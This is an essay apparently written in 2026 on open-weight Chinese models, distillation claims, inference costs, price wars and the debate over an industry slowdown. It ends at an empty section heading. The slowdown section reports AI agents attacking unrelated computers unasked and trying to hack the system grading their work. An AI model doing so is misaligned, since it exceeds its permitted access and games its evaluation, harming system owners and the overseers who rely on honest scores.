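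In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. By contrast, they thought nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. An open model six months behind gives people roughly what the best closed model on sale could do half a year earlier. That is far from the future Liu fears, although people who can use the newest models keep an advantage in the hardest work.

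### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

American companies and officials say Chinese developers kept the gap small partly by distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone distil its models. But Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models.

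The White House accused Chinese groups of large-scale distillation on 23 April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 reported about 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It divided these among DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, and put DeepSeek's part at just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total. Michael Horowitz, another of the Council on Foreign Relations fellows, attributes all of the accounts and exchanges to DeepSeek, which contradicts Anthropic's announcement.

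Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records. Even if they are right, they show that people connected with these companies collected answers, but not how much those answers improved a model. McGuire writes that distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs, but gives no calculation.

If each exchange contained roughly 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 0.3 billion tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the more than 32 trillion in V4's training data. All 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about a thousandth. DeepSeek could not have got most of V4's general knowledge from these exchanges. But developers use much less text in post-training, where a small number of excellent examples can help a great deal. DeepSeek could also have used accounts that Anthropic did not find, or copied other companies'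 models.

DeepSeek denied a similar accusation about R1. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's underlying model had probably absorbed AI-written text already on the web. Outsiders can't check this account, or rule out distillation in V4, because DeepSeek keeps its training data private.

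Kimi K3's uneven results are weaker evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why it did so badly at cyber exploits. A distilled model could have this weakness if the original refused most requests for attack code, leaving few examples to learn from. But Kimi K3's results would also be uneven if Moonshot had tuned it to popular benchmarks or spent less on training it for cybersecurity.

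Distillation cannot explain everything DeepSeek has achieved. McGuire, who is otherwise very critical, credits V4 with a new attention design that handles a million tokens with a fraction of the compute V3 needed. DeepSeek could not have learned that design from Claude's answers, which do not show how Claude calculates attention. It could not have learned the kernels Liu writes from those answers either.

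### Can a model that follows be a counterweight?

Even if open developers depend on closed ones, they can still limit what a leading company charges. When a company sells access to its best model, competitors can learn from the model's answers. If they can offer something similar six months later, the company can charge a high price only for those six months. It makes little difference to customers whether the competitors invented their methods or copied them.

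The dependence matters more if the leader keeps its best model for its own use, because competitors then can't copy its answers. Open models would be least able to keep up in the situation Liu fears most, where the strongest AI is reserved for a few.

The leading companies and the US government could also make copying harder while the models remain on sale. Companies can check customers' identities, block suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning behind an answer. Jessica Brandt, the third Council on Foreign Relations fellow, suggests financial sanctions and trade restrictions on firms that distil American models. McGuire thinks that fully cutting off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools could extend the American lead to years. His forecast combines several measures, so it doesn't show how much distillation has narrowed the gap, and no public test has isolated its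 effect.

Open models also depend on one another. Brand and Lambert write that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in training Nemotron. If DeepSeek had learned from Claude, some of what it learned could have passed from a Chinese open model to Nemotron, an American one. Publishing models makes this easy, but it also means that several apparently independent open models could fall behind together if the closed models they learned from became unavailable.

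## Who gains when a model's weights are published?

Companies, universities and cloud providers with data-centre chips can run DeepSeek's published models themselves. Most other people gain indirectly, because several companies can sell the same model and have to compete on price. Publishing the weights does little to change who owns the chips, so part of the money spent on running the models still goes to the companies that dominate computing.

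### Who can run V4?

To run a large model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all the weights in the fast memory attached to its chips. The minimum number of chips is therefore:

parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4*. The final version from August has 1.7 trillion, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* notes, because DeepSeek attached a module that drafts several tokens ahead. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, the original V4-Pro would fill 1,600 GB, or 12 H200s. But DeepSeek stores most of the weights in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte each. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, puts the actual files at about 865 GB, or 0.54 bytes per parameter:

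1.6 trillion × 0.54 bytes ÷ 141 GB ≈ 6.1

Seven H200 chips could hold the weights, but servers usually have eight, and the model needs the spare memory for the text its users are working on. NVIDIA's instructions for V4-Pro also call for eight H200s. Eight of the older H100s don't have enough memory. For a larger installation, the instructions call for 32 H200s, with some processing prompts while others generate answers, an approach Liu worked on as a student in DistServe.

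V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in Engram, a pair of lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. The files total about 511 GB. vLLM's guide to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash adds a fifth for working space, bringing the total to 614 GB, the memory of 4.4 H200s. The tables need very little calculation, so an operator can move them to the server's ordinary memory and run the rest on four H200s or two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Yotta Labs (2026), another seller of computing, considers eight chips the practical minimum for this model and two H200s enough for the older V4-Flash.

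Spheron charged $4.80 an hour for each H200 on 3 November. The table shows what it would cost to rent enough of them around the clock. The file size for V4-Flash is an estimate from its 284 billion parameters.

| Model | Files | H200s | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | about 155 GB | 2 | $84,000 |
| V4.1-Flash | 511 GB | 4 | $168,000 |
| V4-Pro | 865 GB | 8 | $336,000 |

Very few individuals can run even the smallest of these. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about 140 GB of memory even at four bits per parameter, and gaming graphics cards have a few dozen gigabytes. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF* repackages the model for people who want to run it on their own computers, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* includes settings for the DGX Station, a workstation with a single large Nvidia chip.

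A university department could afford to run V4.1-Flash, since renting four H200s for 40 hours a week would cost about $40,000 a year. A medium-sized company could run any of the three, and a cloud provider could run thousands of copies.

Renting the chips rarely saves money, though. Four H200s rent for $19.20 an hour, which would buy 32 million tokens of V4.1-Flash's output from DeepSeek at off-peak prices. At 50 tokens a second, one person uses 180,000 an hour, so the chips would have to serve about 180 people continuously to match DeepSeek's price. Counting DeepSeek's charges for input would lower that number, but an office whose staff ask a few questions a day would still spend less by buying access. Organisations run the model themselves mainly because they want to keep their data private, change the model or be sure that nobody can withdraw it.

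### How DeepSeek makes each answer cheaper

V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 61 layers contains 384 blocks of weights called experts, but uses only six of them for any one token, plus one that always runs. The model therefore uses 49 billion weights per token, about 3% of the total, and needs roughly 3% of the computation it would need if it used them all.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces calculation, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. On a server with one user, most of the expensive memory therefore holds weights that are idle at any given moment. A host with thousands of users keeps nearly all of the weights busy, so it can sell access to V4-Pro cheaply, while the model remains awkward to run at home.

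DeepSeek split V4.1-Flash into two halves of 20 layers. The first half processes the prompt, and the second half runs in full only when the model writes. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This suits agents, which read far more than they write.

The next saving concerns the memory each user takes up. When a model writes a token, attention compares it with the earlier ones. To avoid repeating old calculations, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which shows how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Together these make up the KV cache. In a common design, its size is:

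bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. With 61 layers, eight key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, the result is:

2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 ≈ 250,000 bytes

A million-token conversation would fill 250 GB of memory. An eight-H200 server has about that much left after loading V4-Pro, so it could handle one such conversation at a time.

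V4-Pro's 128 attention heads instead share one stored entry, which serves as both key and value. Each entry has 512 numbers and takes up about 576 bytes. About half of the layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and the others merge every 128. The indexer, which selects entries for attention, adds about 17 bytes per token in each layer that merges by four. The cache is then:

30 × (576 ÷ 4 + 17) + 31 × 576 ÷ 128 ≈ 5,000 bytes

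This is 2% of the common design, the same figure DeepSeek reports. The server could now hold about 50 conversations of a million tokens each, instead of one.

In V4.1-Flash, only four of the 40 layers store long-range entries of their own, and most of the others read from those four. DeepSeek also cut most of the stored numbers to four bits, so an entry takes 356 bytes, including the indexer's part. Three of the four layers merge pairs of tokens, and the fourth keeps every token separate:

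356 × (3 ÷ 2 + 1) = 890 bytes

The cache for a million tokens now takes up less than 1 GB. By DeepSeek's count, it is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's and 437 times smaller than that of the company's first model.

Even with a small cache, comparing each new token with a million others would take a long time. The indexer avoids most of this work by giving each entry a rough score:

score = sum over the indexer's heads of w × max(0, q · k)

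Here q represents the information needed at the current token, k briefly describes the stored entry, and w is the weight the model gives that head. V4-Pro attends only to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and the latest 128 tokens. Merging every four tokens into one entry reduces a million tokens to 250,000 entries, so the model selects about 0.4% of them.

The indexer still has to score all 250,000. V4.1-Flash reduces that work in its second half, where the first layer scans all of them and keeps up to 16,384 candidates. Later indexers search only those candidates, and each picks 512. As a result, the computation per output token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

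### Which part is Liu's?

Liu wrote the main attention kernel, which runs after the indexer has selected entries. It compares the current token with those entries and combines their contents. DeepSeek's paper on V4.1-Flash describes a kernel that does this together with the steps just before and after it, such as adding information about each token's position. This saves time because the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. The paper credits the kernel to FlashMLA, a software library by "Li and Liu", the second of whom is presumably Liu Shengyu.

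Liu's kernel is one of 11 that the chip runs at each generation step in most layers of V4.1-Flash. The small cache comes from the model's architecture, not the kernel. But picking a few hundred entries scattered through a long text saves little time unless code like Liu's lets the chip fetch them quickly. Other hosts benefit too, since vLLM's guide recommends a FlashMLA kernel for some installations on Blackwell chips.

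### What happened to prices

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek charges a fiftieth as much for input already in the cache as for new input, according to the prices that TechNode (2026) reported. Agents benefit most from this, because they resend their whole history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens, and so sends 10 million tokens in all. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, that would cost $1.50 as new input but 3 cents from the cache. If the agent also wrote 1,000 tokens at each step, the output would cost 6 cents.

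DeepSeek's prices have risen as well as fallen. Prices on an early list for V4 were much lower than those in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which applied shortly before V4.1-Flash came out. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, with off-peak and peak rates where DeepSeek had both.

| Model | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, early price | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash, before 10 September | 0.22–0.44 | 0.66–1.32 |
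| V4-Pro, early price | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| V4-Pro, before 10 September | 0.66–1.32 | 1.98–3.96 |
| V4.1-Flash | 0.15–0.30 | 0.60–1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | 4.00 | 20.00 |

OpenAI, by contrast, cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Three weeks later it cut the price of Sol, the largest of the three, by a fifth for input and a third for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described this cut as a promotion that would last until at least 21 November.

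The journalist Liu Sha (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Anthropic had dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5. The company also launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the lower prices of American models to customers switching to Chinese ones. OpenAI, however, said it cut prices in July because it had made its models more efficient to run. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol helped by finding calculations the company could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Liu expects AI to take over similar work from him.

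Both explanations can be true. Lower costs allowed OpenAI to cut its prices, and competition gave it a reason to pass the savings on to customers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions efficiency and pressure from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI made its deepest cut on the model that competes most directly with DeepSeek on price. But OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic, and costs were already falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Nobody has worked out how much of the summer's price cuts was due to open models.

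Closed models can also be cheaper. Luna's output costs the same as V4.1-Flash's at peak times, and Yotta Labs reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna has been cheaper than V4.1-Flash since 22 September. DeepSeek may have helped bring about that price, but customers don't need anyone's weights to benefit from it.

DeepSeek's low prices also hurt other developers that publish their models. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 8% on the day V4.1-Flash came out, according to Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026). If smaller developers gave up, fewer companies could build strong models, which is the opposite of what Liu wants. AI Proem's *Part 1*, a newsletter essay on V4, argues that the pressure may be temporary because DeepSeek's competitors can lower their own costs by adopting its published designs.

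### Who uses open models?

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, recorded 2.4 million downloads of V4-Flash in 30 days in mid-2026, according to DEV.co, which copies its figures. This does not mean that millions of people use the weights, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and few people own a computer that could run it.

Adaptations are better evidence that people are using a model. By mid-2025, developers had published more than 113,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Much of the difference is probably due to size. Some Qwen models are small enough for a student to adapt on a single chip, while DeepSeek's main models are far too large for that. By this measure, people building on open models gained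 more from Alibaba than from DeepSeek.

OpenRouter's figures cover paid use. Liu Sha reports that Chinese models took eight of the top ten places by number of tokens in the month to August. But they received the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. Customers seem to use the cheap models for bulk work and pay more for American models when quality matters.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. They estimated that users would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks.

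That figure is probably too high. It depends on benchmarks reflecting what customers need, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A company may also have good reasons to stay with its supplier, such as reliability, support or the cost of rebuilding its software. But the study shows a cheap alternative can exist for some time before many customers adopt it.

### Chips, clouds and customers

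In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case that openness is unlikely to spread power. They accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and build on. But they argue that publishing a model does not by itself make the industry more democratic, and can even strengthen the few large companies that still control the computing power and the routes to customers.

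Other companies' use of DeepSeek's models fits this argument well. Microsoft offers the smaller V4 model in its own catalogue (*FW-DeepSeek-V4-Flash*), where another company, Fireworks, runs it. Nvidia released a version of the final V4-Pro in its own four-bit format two weeks after DeepSeek published the weights (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia had to pay for DeepSeek's training, and both now have another good model to attract customers to their clouds or chips.

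The cost of running V4-Pro shows how the money divides. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts it at $0.30 per million tokens on one type of Blackwell chip, at the hourly chip costs of the largest cloud companies. The test used 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. For the same mix, DeepSeek's off-peak price in early September averaged:

(8 × $0.66 + 1 × $1.98) ÷ 9 ≈ $0.81

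A host that charged DeepSeek's price would therefore spend about 37 cents of every dollar on chips, if it kept them busy. The rest would cover its other costs and profit, and the MIT licence would not require it to pay DeepSeek. The 37-cent figure also casts doubt on Liang's example of outside hosts with costs twenty times his own. If DeepSeek really charges about six times what it spends on equipment, a large cloud company's costs would be only a little over twice DeepSeek's.

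Distribution may matter even more than chips. AI Proem points out that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can put whichever model works best into their shopping, payment, office and video services, and don't need to make money from the tokens. A cheap open model lowers their costs, while start-ups that depend on selling access to their own models lose income. On this view, DeepSeek's openness takes profit from model builders and gives some of it to companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

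### What the weights still change

Defenders of openness can accept all of this and still argue that published weights reduce the power of the companies that host models. A cloud company that hosts V4-Pro cannot stop another from hosting it too. AI Proem notes that most people pay for hosting rather than for the weights, so developers of open models can still earn money, but they can't charge too much because customers could go elsewhere.

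When a model's weights are published, customers can keep using it after its developer stops offering it, provided another company hosts it. In September, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and redirected its users' requests to V4.1-Flash. A business that had tested its software with the old model might not want the change. It could buy V4-Flash from Yotta Labs, which continued to sell the model at a flat rate with no peak price. If OpenAI retired a closed model, its customers could turn to another seller only if OpenAI had allowed one.

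Published weights can also make users less dependent on one chipmaker. vLLM's guide explains how to run V4.1-Flash on several AMD chips as well as Nvidia's. DeepSeek tested its kernel for V4's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, though the version it published is for Nvidia's. People in the Chinese industry told AI Proem's writer that DeepSeek had delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips. If so, DeepSeek did expensive work that could help other Chinese companies depend less on Nvidia. This would make the chip market more competitive, but Huawei still has to manufacture enough chips.

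Outsiders can inspect a model whose weights are published. They can work out how much memory V4-Pro needs, time it on different chips and check whether a host's price is reasonable, which they can't do for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI has not published its weights. Researchers can also study what happens inside an open model as it answers, although without the training data they often can't tell where a behaviour came from.

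Other developers gain most from being able to adapt an open model. They can retrain it for a language, a profession or a company's own documents and keep the result, and they can also borrow its design. AI Proem describes Chinese developers as working almost like departments of one company, with DeepSeek solving basic efficiency problems while others focus on coding, agents or video. This spreads the ability to build models more widely than cheap access alone could, at least among companies that already have engineers and chips.

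Liu Sha interviewed two users whose experiences show how much difference this makes. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on a local server, so no supplier can take his copy away. He finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. Cheng Xiao, a video creator in Chengdu who spoke under a pseudonym, uses Claude through a VPN and an intermediary because Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China. When Anthropic blocked his latest account, several Chinese open models were available, but he switched to Codex, an OpenAI coding tool that normally runs on the company's closed models.

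## Would a slowdown agreed by the leading companies protect the public or their lead?

An agreed slowdown could protect both the public and the companies' lead, depending on what they agreed to limit. Limiting the speed of progress would keep the companies in their present order, while a ceiling on how capable models may become would let others catch up if they could get the chips. Dario Amodei's September proposal set off the dispute in which people read Liu's essay. He has since come to favour a form of ceiling, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead over China.

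### What Amodei proposed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traces the public argument to that post, which had 172 million views by X's count.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the pace could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

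Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

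He did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
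2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that everyone is complying.

Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan openly included keeping the lead, as he said companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

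Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same access, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk also backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *Should we pace AI self improvement* (Fist and Khan) reports that more than 1,300 people from every American frontier company signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

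### Speed limits and ceilings

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both improve at the same pace. The table shows how far behind the follower would be a year later under different rules.

| Rule | Months behind after a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 6 |
| Both go half as fast | 12 |
| Only the leader goes half as fast | 0 |
| Neither may pass the leader's present level | 0 |

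When both companies halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower needs twice as long to cover it. A follower that accepts this limit can't catch up unless it finds a way to improve faster than the leader within the rules. Under a ceiling on ability, the follower catches up after six months and the leader loses its advantage.

The example assumes that the follower does not depend on the leader. If the follower learns partly from the leader's published models, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing, it will slow down when the leader does. And a ceiling helps only followers with enough computing power to reach it.

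Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress. In September he suggested doing this by either limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards. By the end of November he preferred the second option, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). A company could then go beyond that level of capability only by showing that its model was safe, so the rule would restrict the leading companies first.

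### Why critics suspected self-interest

Anthropic was ahead commercially when Amodei asked for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was beating OpenAI, had managed two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concluded that the industry could not be trusted to restrain itself. In *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about the same article, Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

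Karpf also criticised the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish a bank that doesn't. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such power, so they might expose a broken promise but couldn't punish the company for it.

The investor Michael Burry, whose bet against the American housing market inspired the film *The Big Short*, instead accused Anthropic and OpenAI of promoting themselves by talking about an apocalypse while seeking trillion-dollar valuations, according to Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026). On this view, companies advertise how powerful their products are by warning that they are dangerous. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reported that by October he was hoping for a market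 crash that would stop both companies' stock market listings.

Burry's criticism is about share prices, not smaller competitors. A company could profit from a share price raised by frightening talk even if nobody slowed down. Anthropic completed its listing, and on 30 November Amodei announced new limits on the company's own work. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the limits to hurt the business much, though one morning's trading is no evidence of why Amodei adopted them.

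Burry's theory might explain why executives would exaggerate a danger to sell shares, but it does not explain why Coxon resigned from Anthropic over that danger and accused both companies of making it worse. Coxon also wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

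American law generally allows a company to slow down by itself but not to agree with competitors to hold back better products, because customers would then pay for worse ones. The subscribers therefore need to show that the leaders made an agreement, not just that they expressed the same opinion. Altman's post is weak evidence of an agreement. He supported pacing in general terms, but his only definite promise was to admit evaluators, and he named no limit on any model.

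If the companies set a common limit and checked that everyone kept to it, the agreement would protect much better against a race. It would also be easier to attack in court, because the companies would look much more like a cartel. A government could resolve this by setting the limit itself, which would also take the decision away from the companies that stand to gain.

### The case for pacing

The best argument for an agreement starts from Bostrom's point that a developer who pauses for safety may lose the lead to someone less careful. An agreement removes that risk. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a scheme for this. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others all pause the relevant work until adequate safeguards are in place, so the company that finds the danger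 loses no ground by admitting it.

This argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true, and the agents' attacks happened whether or not Anthropic gained from the publicity. The evaluators' access would also let outsiders find out what the company was doing without relying on its good faith. Anthropic has begun publishing figures that they could check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

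In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers the charge of self-interest by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top": it adopts a responsible practice, which attracts staff and so pushes competitors to copy it. He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

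Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who wants AI to slow down, is only partly convinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. He objects that Anthropic's attempt to stay in front encourages others to race, and argues that a company can set a good example from second place.

Amodei's proposals for legislation are better evidence than his account of the company's past. He wants companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally, as well as those they sell. Under his proposals, a government agency could block a training run, including one of Anthropic's, and states could pass stricter laws. Obeying the rules would not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be more likely to ask for one weak national law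 that overrode the states. Still, even strict rules might favour large companies, which can more easily pay for tests, lawyers and evaluators.

Including internal models is directly relevant to Liu's fears, because if the government restricted only the sale of powerful models, companies could keep the best ones for themselves and gain an even larger advantage over everyone else. Amodei would also make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has voluntarily adopted.

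In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also discussed extreme concentrations of wealth and counted AI companies among those who might misuse AI to gain power. In the September essay, he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He and Liu both fear that AI could concentrate power, but Amodei looks to elected governments and outside inspection for protection. Liu wants everyone to have the technology, and a promise of public oversight does not oblige Anthropic to give anyone its models.

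### Why the proposal looked hostile from China

Amodei calls for restraint, but he wants the United States to pursue agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". To a Chinese engineer, he is asking Chinese developers to slow down while also trying to deny them chips. He supports the controls because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks the controls make a slowdown possible, since they stop China from using the time to overtake.

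American critics attacked this position from both sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that any slowdown would help China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but argued that Amodei had asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also saw a contradiction: if AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control, it is not obvious that the country that builds it first will control it.

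Zhang suggests why many Chinese readers did not take Amodei's safety concerns at face value. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she explained his case for democratic dominance of AI to a Chinese attendee who had worked around the technology for years. The attendee was baffled that this was his whole argument.

According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing look at company accounts and opinion polls to explain what Americans do. They expect to find a coordinated plan against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist decades, so they often miss how sincere Americans are in their beliefs and how much they disagree with each other. Chinese technologists grew up in an international research community and thought they shared its hopes and its business sense. They are now furious to discover that some American colleagues see themselves as fighting a new cold war. Zhang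 worries that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are concluding that only hostility to China motivates those researchers.

Her evidence is mostly conversations and online comments, which can't show how common this view is. But Amodei has given people plenty of reason to hold it. He told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Someone who hears that and then hears a request to slow down can distrust the request without believing in a conspiracy.

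People who distrust Amodei can still support restraint. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese scientists signed a joint statement in Beijing with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other Western researchers. The statement, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, included a red line against AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and help. This is very close to Amodei's greatest worry. Liu, too, calls the race cruel and self-destructive. The two governments have also begun to cooperate a little. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

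### The proposals of November and December

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement, so a company that broke the limits would face only criticism.

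Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Researchers calculate it from the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee's comment that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A company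 like DeepSeek could therefore stay below a limit on computing power and still build very capable models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily manipulate it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

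DeepSeek's V4-Flash is an example of the first problem. DeepSeek turned the April preview into the much stronger July version by redoing only the later training. Perplexity measured before that stage would be the same for both versions, so a limit based on perplexity alone would not have counted the improvement.

### How limits would treat open-weight developers

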